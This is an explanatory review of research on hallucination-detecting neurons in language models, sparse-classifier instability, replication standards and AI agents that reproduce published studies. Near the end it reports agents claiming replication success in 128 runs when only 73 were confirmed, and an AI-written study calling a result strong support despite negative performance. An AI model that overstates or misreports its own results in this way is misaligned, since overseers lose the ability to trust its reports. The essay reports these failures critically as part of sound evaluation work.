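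The number of H-neurons depends partly on the penalty chosen. In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, Nguyen describes repeating the method as a personal project on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. He found 38 neurons, which detected hallucinations on new TriviaQA questions with 76.5% accuracy. With a penalty one-third as strong, the classifier used 219 neurons and its accuracy rose to 80.5%, according to the project's overview, *Detection Is Not Enough*. Cavus and colleagues used the same model, questions and penalty as Nguyen's main run, but their own labelling procedure, and found only nine. All three counts are below 0.1% of the model's 348,160 feed-forward neurons, so this part of the claim holds, but the claim doesn't identify one particular set.

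### What the original study reported

The original researchers trained their classifiers on TriviaQA and tested them on single answers to new questions. They also tested them on general web questions from NQ-Open and biomedical questions from BioASQ, neither of which was used in training. For Gemma 3 4B, the classifiers were more accurate than ones using random neurons by 14.9 percentage points on TriviaQA, 15.0 on BioASQ and 11.0 on NQ-Open.

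They also applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the pre-trained versions of their six models, before instruction training. The AUROC stayed above chance on all three collections. Neuron numbers can carry over here, unlike in the retrained image networks, because instruction training starts from the pre-trained weights.

To test whether the selected neurons play a causal role, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 while the model answered prompts containing false premises, misleading passages, unfounded doubts about a correct answer, or harmful requests. They measured over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a prompt at the expense of truth or safety. Compliance generally rose with the factor, though not always steadily. For example, as the factor increased, Gemma 3 4B gave in to unfounded doubts more often at first and then less often.

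Nguyen's project partly confirms this. Amplifying his 38 neurons raised compliance with misleading passages by 6.3 points, while changing random neurons had no clear effect. However, 86% of the test items gave the same result at every strength.

### Two results on transfer

Vaddi and Vaddi asked five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions on each of six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and security flaws in code. For every model and subject, they trained a sparse classifier and tested it on all six subjects. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject the classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others.

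They describe this as a loss of about 28% of the classifier's discriminative power, which understates it. Chance is 0.5, so the classifier's advantage over chance fell from 0.283 to 0.063, a loss of 78%.

Some of the individual results are unreliable. For six of the 30 combinations of model and subject, the AUROC in the main results lies outside the paper's 95% confidence interval. For Llama-3.1-8B on finance, the main figure is 0.890, but the interval is 0.529 to 0.777. The appendix estimates average 0.793, though, so the overall gap doesn't depend on which set of figures is right.

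Cavus and colleagues tested transfer between the three collections from the original study, using Gemma 3 4B:

| AUROC, by training collection | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

All six transfers are above chance, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.83 for classifiers tested on their own collection. The September study also found a loss, but less than half as large as the one in April.

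An AUROC above chance also doesn't make a classifier ready to use on new questions, because AUROC doesn't depend on the classifier's cut-off. The BioASQ classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.502 on TriviaQA and 0.500 on NQ-Open, which is no better than chance. Setting a better cut-off would require labelled answers from the new collection, much as Vaddi and Vaddi recommend calibrating detectors for each subject.

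### Why the results differ

The two studies had no models in common, and they also differed in their questions and labels:

| | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | One open-ended collection, five with fixed answer options | Three open-ended collections |
| Label "hallucinated" | The model's answer is wrong | None of ten responses is right |
| Questions left out | Those with unusable responses | Those with one to nine right responses |
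| Models | Five, from five developers | Gemma 3 4B |

The questions probably matter most. In the April study, only TriviaQA requires the model to state a fact in its own words. In the finance task, the model classifies a sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and in the code task it judges whether a piece of code has a security flaw. Few people would call a wrong answer to either a hallucination. Nearly every transfer in this study changed both the subject and the type of task, while the September transfers kept the task the same.

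The highest transfer scores, 0.698 and 0.722, were between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects require structured reasoning. But these are the only two collections with conventional multiple-choice questions, so the shared format could explain the result just as well. Moral judgement and code also share a format, with two possible answers each, and transfer between them was close to chance. This is only weak evidence against the format explanation, because the code classifiers scored just 0.585 on code itself and so had little to transfer.

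*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the two explanations. It tested four models on medical questions, using two collections of multiple-choice exam questions and two of yes/no questions about research papers. Averaged across the models, the detector's AUROC was 0.77 on its own collection, 0.66 on the other collection of the same type, and 0.55 on the collections of the other type. Transfer can therefore almost disappear without a change of subject. This doesn't prove that format is the cause, because exam questions and research questions also differ in content.

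The labels may also have made the September task easier. Leaving out questions with mixed results removes the cases where the model is least consistent. Cavus and colleagues also counted refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model declined ten times would be labeled "hallucinated". The original researchers excluded such questions. A classifier trained with the September labels could partly be detecting refusals, which might look similar on all three collections.

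Testing these explanations would require changing one thing at a time. For example, one could ask one model the same TriviaQA questions with and without answer options, then compare results on open-ended questions from law, finance and science.

### Classifier transfer and neuron overlap

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude from poor transfer between subjects that different subjects involve different populations of neurons. Poor transfer doesn't establish this, because a classifier consists of a list of neurons and a weight for each. It can fail on a new subject because the neurons carry no information there, or because they carry information that needs different weights.

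One of their own results, from Nemotron-Mini-4B, illustrates the problem. The classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement. Reversing its predictions would give 0.790, far better than its 0.563 on code. So its neurons do carry information about mistakes in moral judgement, but with the opposite sign. This could happen if the classifier had learned to recognise which of two answers the model was about to give, and the model's mistakes were mostly "yes" in one task and mostly "no" in the other.

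Testing whether two subjects involve the same neurons requires selecting neurons separately for each subject and comparing the lists. Vaddi and Vaddi compared lists only within a subject, by retraining each classifier with five random seeds. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.467, which means that two lists of equal length would share about 64% of their neurons. Retraining on the same questions therefore doesn't always select the same neurons.

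Cavus and colleagues did compare the lists of neurons between collections. In Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons (a Jaccard overlap of 0.286), TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one (0.077), and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet the BioASQ classifier scored 0.646 on NQ-Open, and the NQ-Open classifier scored 0.809 on BioASQ. A classifier can therefore transfer between collections whose lists share no neurons, if the neurons it uses are also informative about the other collection.

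A method between these two is to keep the list of neurons but train new weights. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, selected neurons on simple factual prompts and used them to train new classifiers for two other datasets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. With the same number of inputs, these classifiers did about as well as ones trained on the residual stream. This is good evidence that the selected neurons are informative on new questions, but random neurons were also competitive when the sets were larger.

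### Why sparse regression chooses between similar neurons

Suppose neurons A and B always make the same contribution, and the best prediction requires a total weight of 2. The classifier could give all the weight to A, all of it to B, or 1 to each. The L1 penalty is 2λ in all three cases, so it doesn't determine how the weight is split.

Now suppose A's contributions are 1% larger than B's. A then needs a weight of only 1.98 to have the same effect, so the solution with the smallest total weight gives all of it to A and none to B. In a new sample of questions, B might have the slight advantage and replace A completely. A tiny difference therefore determines which neuron appears on the list, even though both are equally good predictors.

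An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. If two identical neurons have a total weight of 2, the penalty is 4λ (2²) when one neuron has all the weight and 2λ (1² + 1²) when they share it equally, so the classifier splits the weight. Comparing the two kinds of classifier can therefore show whether a sparse list left out similar neurons.

### The five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues turned this problem into five checks, with a warning level for most of them:

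1. Correlation: for each selected neuron, find the unselected neuron whose contributions correlate most strongly with its own. The warning level is a correlation above 0.7 for more than about 30% of the selected neurons.
2. Stability: repeat the selection on at least five bootstrap samples of the training data and calculate the average Jaccard overlap between the lists. The warning level is below 0.7.
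3. Sparse and dense rankings: train a classifier with an L2 penalty, take its highest-ranked neurons, and see how many are on the sparse list. The warning level is below 50%.
4. Intervention controls: compare the effect of changing the selected neurons with that of changing random neurons from the same layers.
5. Overlap between datasets and models: repeat the whole selection on other data and in other models. The warning level is an overlap at or near zero.

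Here are the results of the first three checks for Gemma 3 4B. (The TriviaQA results come from a separate run that selected ten neurons instead of nine.)

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| With a correlation above 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Overlap between bootstrap lists | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with dense ranking | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 correlate strongly with an unselected one. This suggests that the classifier could have used other neurons, but it doesn't show that they would detect hallucinations equally well. A correlation of 0.7 means that one neuron accounts for about half of the variation in the other, and the half they share might have nothing to do with hallucination. A more direct test would be to exclude the selected neurons and retrain the classifier, as in the removal test for the sentiment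 neuron.

The bootstrap here measures which neurons the method selects, whereas the one for image networks measured which label a neuron gets. An overlap of 0.47 is moderate but far above chance, since two random lists of ten would share a neuron only about once in 3,500 attempts. The method repeatedly selects many of the same neurons, and the uncertainty is mostly about which of several good candidates it keeps.

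The third check gave the most striking results, but it relied on very short lists. For NQ-Open, it compared only the top four neurons out of 348,160. If the four selected neurons ranked between fifth and twentieth in the dense classifier, the agreement would still be 0%. Reporting their ranks would show whether the dense classifier gives them little weight or only slightly less than its top four.

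In the fifth check, no neuron was on all three lists, but this is weak evidence of separate mechanisms because one list had only four neurons and changed considerably when the researchers resampled its data. The overlap of 0.286 between TriviaQA and BioASQ is more informative. It is lower than the overlap between bootstrap samples of either collection (0.47 and 0.69), so the choice of questions seems to affect which neurons are listed, in addition to sampling noise.

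They also compared Gemma's TriviaQA list with a BioASQ list from MedGemma 4B, a related medical model, and found three neurons in common. One of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also on Gemma's BioASQ list. They calculate that such overlaps are extremely unlikely for random selections from the whole network. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, because the L1 penalty may favour neurons with large contributions whatever the classifier is supposed to detect. A better baseline would be lists that the same method selected for an unrelated task.

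Cavus and colleagues call their warning levels "empirical guidelines" rather than principled bounds. The stability result for BioASQ is 0.69, just below the warning level of 0.7, and a few different resamples could put it above. Reporting the values therefore makes more sense than counting how many checks a list passes.

### A test of the top-weighted neuron

Nguyen also examined neuron 4288 in layer 20, which had the largest weight in his classifier, 1.65 times the next largest. An appendix, *Neuron 4288*, reports six tests, none of which supported a unique role for the neuron despite its large weight.

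On its own, the neuron detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.590, compared with 0.703 for the best single neuron. Removing it from the classifier lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and it made the largest contribution to the prediction in only 7.4% of examples. Its rank also depended on the strength of the penalty. It was not selected under the strongest penalties, ranked first in the main run, and fell to fifth and then eleventh as the penalty weakened.

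These results are a good reason not to treat a large weight as a sign of importance. The cause is less clear. The appendix's explanation is correlated neurons, but the neuron's highest correlation was only 0.492, well below the level of 0.7 that Cavus and colleagues used. The original claim was also about a set of neurons, so it doesn't depend on any one of them being indispensable. Since this is a personal project on a single model, its results need confirmation elsewhere.

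### Detection without localization

The selected neurons can predict hallucinations even if many others would do so equally well, so detecting hallucinations from these neurons doesn't establish that the signal is localized in them. In the original comparison, the selected neurons predicted hallucinations clearly better than random neurons did, which supports detection and might seem to support localization too.

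Vankadaru and colleagues tested how this advantage depends on the number of neurons. In each model, they took the layer in which hallucinations were easiest to detect and compared its best neurons with random ones from the same layer. The best neurons clearly outperformed the random ones in sets of fewer than about 50, but with about 300 neurons, both did equally well. For Llama-3.1-8B, a detector using 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best detector and 0.815 for one that used the whole layer.

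This is compatible with the original result, since selection matters most when the list is very short. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, so 300 neurons are about 0.07% of the total. A random set from a well-chosen layer can therefore meet the original claim's 0.1% figure and still detect hallucinations well.

The same study found that the best neurons change even within a single response. Its lists of the top 50 neurons at different token positions had a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.032, although the overall pattern of activations stayed similar. These results suggest that information about likely mistakes is spread over many neurons, and Cavus and colleagues conclude roughly the same.

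### Did the September study exceed the original results?

Cavus and colleagues say that their detectors exceeded the original "AUROC gaps" on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the two sets of gaps use different measures and baselines. The original figures are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons, while the new ones are AUROC minus 0.5. For Gemma 3 4B, Cavus and colleagues compare their gaps of 0.311 and 0.474 with original gaps of 0.149 and 0.150.

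The choice of measure alone makes a large difference, and the baseline matters too. Their TriviaQA classifier is 0.311 above chance by AUROC (0.811) and 0.212 above chance by balanced accuracy (0.712). If random neurons predict hallucinations better than chance, which is likely given the results of Vankadaru and colleagues, the original classifier's advantage over chance must be larger than 0.149. Nguyen's accuracy of 76.5% would be 0.265 above chance on a balanced test set, more than the September study achieved.

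The BioASQ comparison is also uneven because the original classifier was trained only on TriviaQA, while the 0.974 score behind the 0.474 gap comes from a classifier trained on BioASQ itself. The closest match in the September study is its classifier trained on TriviaQA and tested on BioASQ, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.781. The study therefore confirms that sparse classifiers can detect hallucinations in this model, but not that its classifiers detect them better than the original ones. To settle that, it would need to report accuracy for its selected neurons and for random ones on the same balanced set of answers.

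### Does suppressing the neurons have a specific effect?

The fourth diagnostic produced the evidence for a causal role. Cavus and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0 or by 2 and measured how often the model answered correctly:

| Share of correct answers | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
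| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

The study concludes that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect beyond that of suppressing random neurons. However, its significance test compares suppression of the selected neurons with the unchanged model, not with suppression of random neurons. On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, so only one point of the drop is specific to the selected neurons.

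Each run had 500 questions, so one point is five questions. Even if the five runs gave 2,500 independent answers per condition, the difference between two separate samples of that size would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Comparing the answers question by question could be more precise, but the paper reports no such test and no spread for the random neurons. On BioASQ, the random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as the selected ones did, but in the opposite direction.

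Accuracy fell both when the researchers suppressed the neurons and when they doubled the activations. This is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the neurons promote hallucination, because suppressing them should then reduce false answers. Suppression may have made the model decline more questions, which counted as incorrect, or any disturbance of these layers may do some damage. Counting false answers and refusals separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

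Other attempts to influence factual accuracy through such neurons have found little effect. When Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three models, the hallucination rate changed by only 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). Vankadaru and colleagues found that intervening on the neurons had no significant advantage over control interventions in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset, although some of these tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could easily have missed an effect.

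These results contradict the original causal claim less directly than they seem to, because that claim was mainly about over-compliance. A set of neurons could make a model more likely to accept a false premise without affecting whether it can name a country's capital. Nguyen's results on misleading passages, which used random neurons as a control, come closest to re-testing the original claim, and they support it for one model.

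## How to weigh a conflicting result against the original claim

The studies of hallucination neurons disagreed partly because they tested different things. Such conflicts are common, because a second study of a neuron rarely repeats the first one exactly. The second study counts against the original claim only if it could have supported that claim and didn't.

### Six questions to ask first

A researcher who finds a conflict can work through these questions in order:

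1. Is it the same neuron in the same network? Results from a retrained network don't bear on the old neuron unless someone has matched it to a new one by their activations.
2. Do both results concern the same strength of claim? The removal test on the sentiment neuron, for example, counted against the claim that a classifier needs it, but not against the claim that it predicts sentiment.
3. Are the measures comparable? For the GPT-2 XL descriptions, a different simulator was enough to change the average score. The safest course is to calculate the original measure on the new data as well.
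4. Could the new dataset have confirmed the concept? ADE20k probably gave the "bus" labels no real test, because it calls buses "autobus". To check for such problems, one can invent a perfect neuron, with an activation of 1 wherever the dataset marks the concept and 0 elsewhere. If even this neuron fails, the dataset can't test the label.
5. Was the sample large enough? A neuron that fires on 80% of dog photographs in the long run will fire on six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time, but almost never on 60 or fewer out of 100. Checking how many neurons have rare high scores takes thousands, as the GPT-2 XL case showed.
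6. Did the controls behave? Random neurons should do badly, and a neuron with a known concept, such as one in a classifier's output layer, should do well.

If the answer to an early question is "no", there is no point in asking the later ones. The first three can usually be answered by careful reading alone. After a "no", the researcher can often fix the problem and repeat the test, for example by searching ADE20k for "autobus". If all six answers are "yes", the conflict counts against the claim.

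A result that agrees with the original claim needs as much scrutiny as one that conflicts with it. Neuron 43 in the concept-induction study fired on most images, whatever they showed, so its firing on images of central reservations was only weak evidence that its label was right.

### Four verdicts

A re-test can then lead to one of four verdicts. The examples use the claim that neuron 40, the dog neuron introduced at the beginning, fires on at least 70% of dog photographs.

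| Verdict | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | All six answers are yes, and the neuron meets a standard fixed before the re-test | It fires on 790 of 1,000 new dog photographs |
| Narrowed in scope | The claim holds on new data from the original source but fails a fair test elsewhere | It fires on 79% of dogs in new photographs from the same website, but on 30% of dogs in street scenes |
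| Undermined | The claim fails a fair test even on new data from the original source | It fires on 30% of dogs in new photographs from the same website |
| Untested | At least one of the six answers is no or unknown | The new collection contains only four dogs |

A causal or localization claim also counts as "undermined" when random neurons do as well as the chosen one. An undermined claim may still be true, and a better test could restore it.

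Each verdict applies to one claim, so a neuron can receive several verdicts. If neuron 40 fires on 79% of dogs but most of the photographs on which it fires show cats, the re-test has confirmed coverage and undermined exclusivity. A researcher who reports only that "the label failed to replicate" leaves out the confirmed coverage claim.

### How far one result should move an opinion

Even a fair test can give the wrong answer, so we need to measure how strong its evidence is. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

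In the BERT study, annotators agreed on a pattern in the top sentences of 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions. Seeing a pattern therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.82, or 0.98, for a neuron against a random direction, which barely changes the odds. If we instead assume that neurons with a real concept always show a pattern, and that other neurons show one as often as random directions do, the ratio is 1/0.82, or 1.22. Seeing a pattern would then raise the probability that a neuron has a real concept from 50% to only 55%.

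A test on a new corpus can be much more informative. Nobody has measured the failure rates, but suppose that a global concept, which holds in all text, would fail such a test 10% of the time, and a dataset-level concept, which holds in only one corpus, would fail it 80% of the time. One failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1, or 8, in favour of a dataset-level concept. If the odds were three to one that the concept was global, the failure changes them to three to eight, which lowers the probability from 75% to 27%. A pass would instead have a ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, in favour of a global concept, and would raise the probability to 93%.

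The ratio of 8 depends on a global concept failing only 10% of the time, and the six questions help keep that rate low. With a small sample, the rate might be 40%, which would reduce the ratio to 2. If the new corpus doesn't contain the concept at all, both kinds of concept always fail and the ratio is 1.

A third possibility is that the label was wrong from the start. A wrong label might fail on a new corpus 95% of the time, compared with 80% for a dataset-level concept. Failure is then only about 1.2 times as likely for a wrong label, so it hardly helps to distinguish the two. New data from the original source would help much more. If a dataset-level concept passes that test 90% of the time and a wrong label 10% of the time, a pass is nine times as likely for the dataset-level concept. Choosing between "narrowed" and "undermined" therefore requires new data from the original source, even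 though the conflict arose elsewhere.

### Why similar datasets are not separate votes

If the label fails on two new corpora and each failure alone shifts the odds 8-fold, together they shift the odds 64-fold only if the two results are independent once we know which kind of concept it is. Two collections of film reviews share vocabulary, length and subject, so whatever made the label fail on one will probably make it fail on the other.

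Suppose the second corpus repeats the first one's result half the time and gives an independent result otherwise. After one failure, a global concept fails again with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and a dataset-level concept with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The second failure therefore has a ratio of only 1.6, and the two together have a ratio of about 13, rather than the 64 that two independent failures would give.

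Agreement between similar datasets is weaker evidence for the same reason. A pass on a second, similar dataset would have a ratio of 1.6 instead of 4.5. Two of the four corpora in the BERT study came from Wikipedia, and two of the four in the re-test of the sentiment neuron contained short film reviews from the same source, so it is better to count three independent datasets in each study than four. Results from unrelated datasets can also all be wrong if the researcher uses the same faulty threshold or unreliable judge for each one.

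### The dead salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some places predicted the emotions in the photographs by chance. Likewise, someone who tests 768 neurons for a concept at the 5% level should expect about 38 to pass even if none of them responds to it.

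*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and that correcting for the number of tests solves only the easy part. It cites studies in which several popular methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate inferred from a limited set of recordings, and argues that researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives.

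The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong, and all of them have appeared among the neuron claims:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings, as image labels did under the bootstrap.
- Misspecification: even the best available explanation fits badly, as many labels for image neurons do.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
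- Mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and claims another, such as reporting that a network uses a concept because a classifier can detect it.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the fundamental problem, and the six questions don't fully deal with it. A label can pass a fair test on a large sample while a rival label passes just as well, as "flower" and "food" both did for one ResNet-18 neuron on Pascal. The paper then recommends reporting every explanation that fits rather than choosing one arbitrarily. For hallucination neurons, that would mean publishing the correlated neurons that the sparse classifier left out, once someone had shown that they work equally well.

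To test an explanation against an untrained network, one applies the whole method to B copies of the network with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the real network beats all 20 random copies, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Any selection made in the trained network must be repeated in each random one. For example, the best of 768 neurons in the trained network must be compared with the best of 768 in each random network, which accounts for the 38 neurons expected to pass by chance.

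The paper's own experiments used linear classifiers on the states of whole layers, not single neurons. One set of classifiers predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the average state of each layer in BERT. The results for every layer were much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 randomly re-initialised copies of the model. When classifiers predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

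A third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained model's word vectors, which explained about 45% of the variation on their own and about 38% after passing through random layers. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so some results do pass this control.

What these results mean for a neuron depends on what was claimed about it. According to the paper, a layer that does no better than a random one may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words. Similarly, neuron 40 still fires on dogs even if untrained networks also have neurons that fire on most dogs, but in that case training may have had little to do with it. The sentiment result is also only a failure to find a difference, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later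 layers.

Another alternative is to test random mixtures of the same neurons, which shows whether single neurons are special, as in the tests on BERT and AlexNet. Shuffling the labels shows what the method finds when there is no relation to find. None of these requires retraining, so computing demands are a poor reason to leave them out. The paper exempts exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them. That seems fair, and researchers found most of these neurons that way, but a label from exploratory work should then count as untested.

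### Claims that a result could refute

Weighing evidence against a claim is possible only if some result would count against it. Leavitt and Morcos argue that research on single neurons relies too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that could turn out to be false. They show how to improve one in four steps:

1. Very weak: neurons that respond to particular features are the foundation of how networks function. "Foundation" is so vague that no result could contradict it.
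2. Weak: if such selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. This could be false, but finding some proves little without knowing how many to expect by chance.
3. Average: if selectivity is necessary for accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy.
4. Strong: removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a combination that represents curves should do more damage than removing single neurons.

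The last version is better mainly because the two hypotheses predict different results, so one experiment can favour either. It still isn't conclusive because, as with the sentiment neuron, other neurons may compensate for those removed, and the removed ones may have been important only earlier in training. Removing a combination of many neurons may also do more damage just because it affects more of the network, so the experiment needs random combinations of the same size as a control.

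A neuron label can go through the same steps. "Neuron 40 is a dog neuron" is close to the first step. A stronger version would name three photograph collections and a threshold for firing. It would predict that, in each collection, the neuron fires on at least 70% of the dogs, and that at least half the photographs on which it fires show a dog when dogs make up 10% of the total. Anyone with the network could check whether this is wrong without arguing about what "dog neuron" means. The original researchers could publish such a prediction with the label, which would give later studies a standard fixed in advance.

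### Labels that hold in one domain

It can seem unfair to doubt a label because it fails on text or images that the original researchers never considered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that an explanation always concerns a network together with a particular distribution of inputs. No explanation is correct independently of its purpose, but how well it fits is an objective matter once researchers have fixed the inputs, the questions and the measure. On this view, if a neuron reliably picks out questions about songs on Quora, that is a real finding about BERT on Quora, regardless of how the neuron behaves on novels.

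This seems right, and it is why "narrowed in scope" is a partly positive verdict. A hospital that processes only its own X-rays could use a neuron label that holds only for those X-rays, as long as someone rechecks the label when the hospital buys a new machine. Almost no labels would qualify if they had to hold for all possible inputs.

But the defence works only if researchers state the domain before they know where the label fails. Otherwise they can defend any label by excluding the data that contradicted it. The paper acknowledges that its framework can't stop people from choosing a task that suits their favourite explanation, and calls only for them to report the choice.

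A narrow domain also makes it harder to tell rival labels apart. According to the paper, asking fewer questions of a network can only increase the number of explanations that answer all of them correctly. On Quora, for example, labels about songs and about nested quotation marks could both fit neuron 221. Text that mentions songs without quotation marks would help to decide between them, but Quora may contain too little of it. Restricting the domain makes a label easier to defend but gives less reason to think it is the right description.

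### AI agents that repeat published analyses

In 2026, several groups tested how well AI agents (language models that plan experiments, write code and run it) could repeat published research. A common way to score the agents is by whether they agree with the original authors. Hardly any of this work concerns single neurons, but it shows what scoring by agreement can miss.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on six published analyses of circuits, groups of components that together perform a task. The components were attention heads and a few feed-forward layers. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, had to work out what each component did, and a second model, GPT-5, matched its descriptions to the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model did when given a fixed set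 of results in a single request.

A conflicting result can cast doubt on the published label. Earlier researchers had described one head in a small Pythia model as attending to the previous token. The agent didn't consistently find this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from the Pile, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. If the agent had been scored by its agreement with the published label, its result would have been counted as an error.

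The 42% only partly refutes the label. A head attending at random to one of 50 earlier tokens would land on the previous one 2% of the time, so this head attends to it far more often than chance. The original label also came from a study of one narrow task, while the Pile contains many kinds of text. The head can fairly be said to attend to the previous token often, but not always.

An agent's agreement with a published finding can also come from memory, in which case it isn't independent confirmation. Without any experiments, Claude listed the heads and their roles in one well-known circuit, which identifies who receives something in sentences such as "John gave a drink to". To test whether the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so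 it did use the evidence. With less noise, its accuracy hardly changed, which could mean either that it remembered the answer or that it could still see the pattern.

They propose a test that doesn't depend on the original authors' opinion. If two heads have the same function, exchanging parts of their weights should barely change the model's output. They scored groups by how much more interchangeable heads were within a group than between groups. The published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. This supports the published groupings but not their descriptions, because interchangeable heads could all have the same wrong label. A version for neurons would have to exchange only their incoming weights, since exchanging all the weights of two neurons in a layer reorders the layer without changing the model's output.

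### Agents tested against known answers

Another way to avoid relying on the authors is to use networks whose workings are known by design. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small networks trained to follow the structure of known programs. The networks contained 163 labelled components, which were attention or feed-forward components rather than single neurons. Language model agents had to assign each component one of five roles and describe what it did.

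With four language models, the agents chose the right role for 67% to 79% of components. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44% (72 of 163). The agents' descriptions scored much lower, between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1, so a correct category often came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses but failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code didn't run. The networks the agents studied are much smaller than real language models, which limits how well the percentages apply to them.

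A third option is to check the work itself. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reads a study's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist. They tested it on 30 studies of how networks work, 10 written by people and 20 by AI agents. One of the human-written studies was the GPT-2 study of universal neurons, but most of the others concerned components other than neurons.

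The agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks, compared with about 45% on average when it couldn't run the code. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts had found, and reported 51 others. The count of 51 may be too generous, because the agent ran three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, so a single false alarm was enough. Also, only one expert examined each study.

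Someone who compared only conclusions would miss some of the errors. One AI-written study agreed with the original paper, saying that its results "strongly supports" the published circuit, although the circuit it tested had −4.2% of the full model's performance. The experts also caught a mistake that the agent had missed, in which a study of multilingual instructions presented +0.13 as a neuron's effect across the whole task, when the value came from translation only.

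### Replication in machine learning generally

Larger replication projects cover machine learning as a whole, so they can't show how often neuron labels hold up, but they show how unreliable a single attempt can be. They also define success differently. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), agents regenerate a figure missing from a paper, and people rank several attempts by the quality of the science, not by whether the graphs look the same. Because the ranking only compares attempts with each other, the top-ranked one may still be wrong.

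*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) set a target number and a tolerance for each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers before any agent started. Four agents tried each paper once. They claimed success in 128 of the 400 runs, but a separate model that checked the logs confirmed only 73. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the code, data and trained weights were all public. Without public code, no agent reproduced more than 15%.

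In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully, but its results fell outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues say they can't separate the agents' errors from differences in random seeds and hardware, because no person repeated the same experiments on their computers.

An agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against the paper. If all the results with public code, data and weights were correct, the best agent failed on 59% of correct results. Even if it always failed on wrong ones, a failure would be only 1.7 times (1/0.59) as likely for a wrong result as for a correct one. A confirmed success is more informative, as long as an agent rarely reaches the reported number when the paper is wrong. The study left out the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of cost. If an agent failed less often on correct results, its failures would be stronger evidence.

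The largest effort invited the public to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) asked participants to publish claim-by-claim logs of their agents' work between 15 July and 2 August, and welcomed several attempts at the same paper. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* counts 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers. An automated judge marked at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and at least one as false or disputed in 23%.

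Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, 11% of the total. The rate must be higher among papers with more than one attempt, since only those papers could produce a conflict. When two teams disagree about a claim in a paper, at most one of them can be right, so a reader who had seen only one team's log could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about it.
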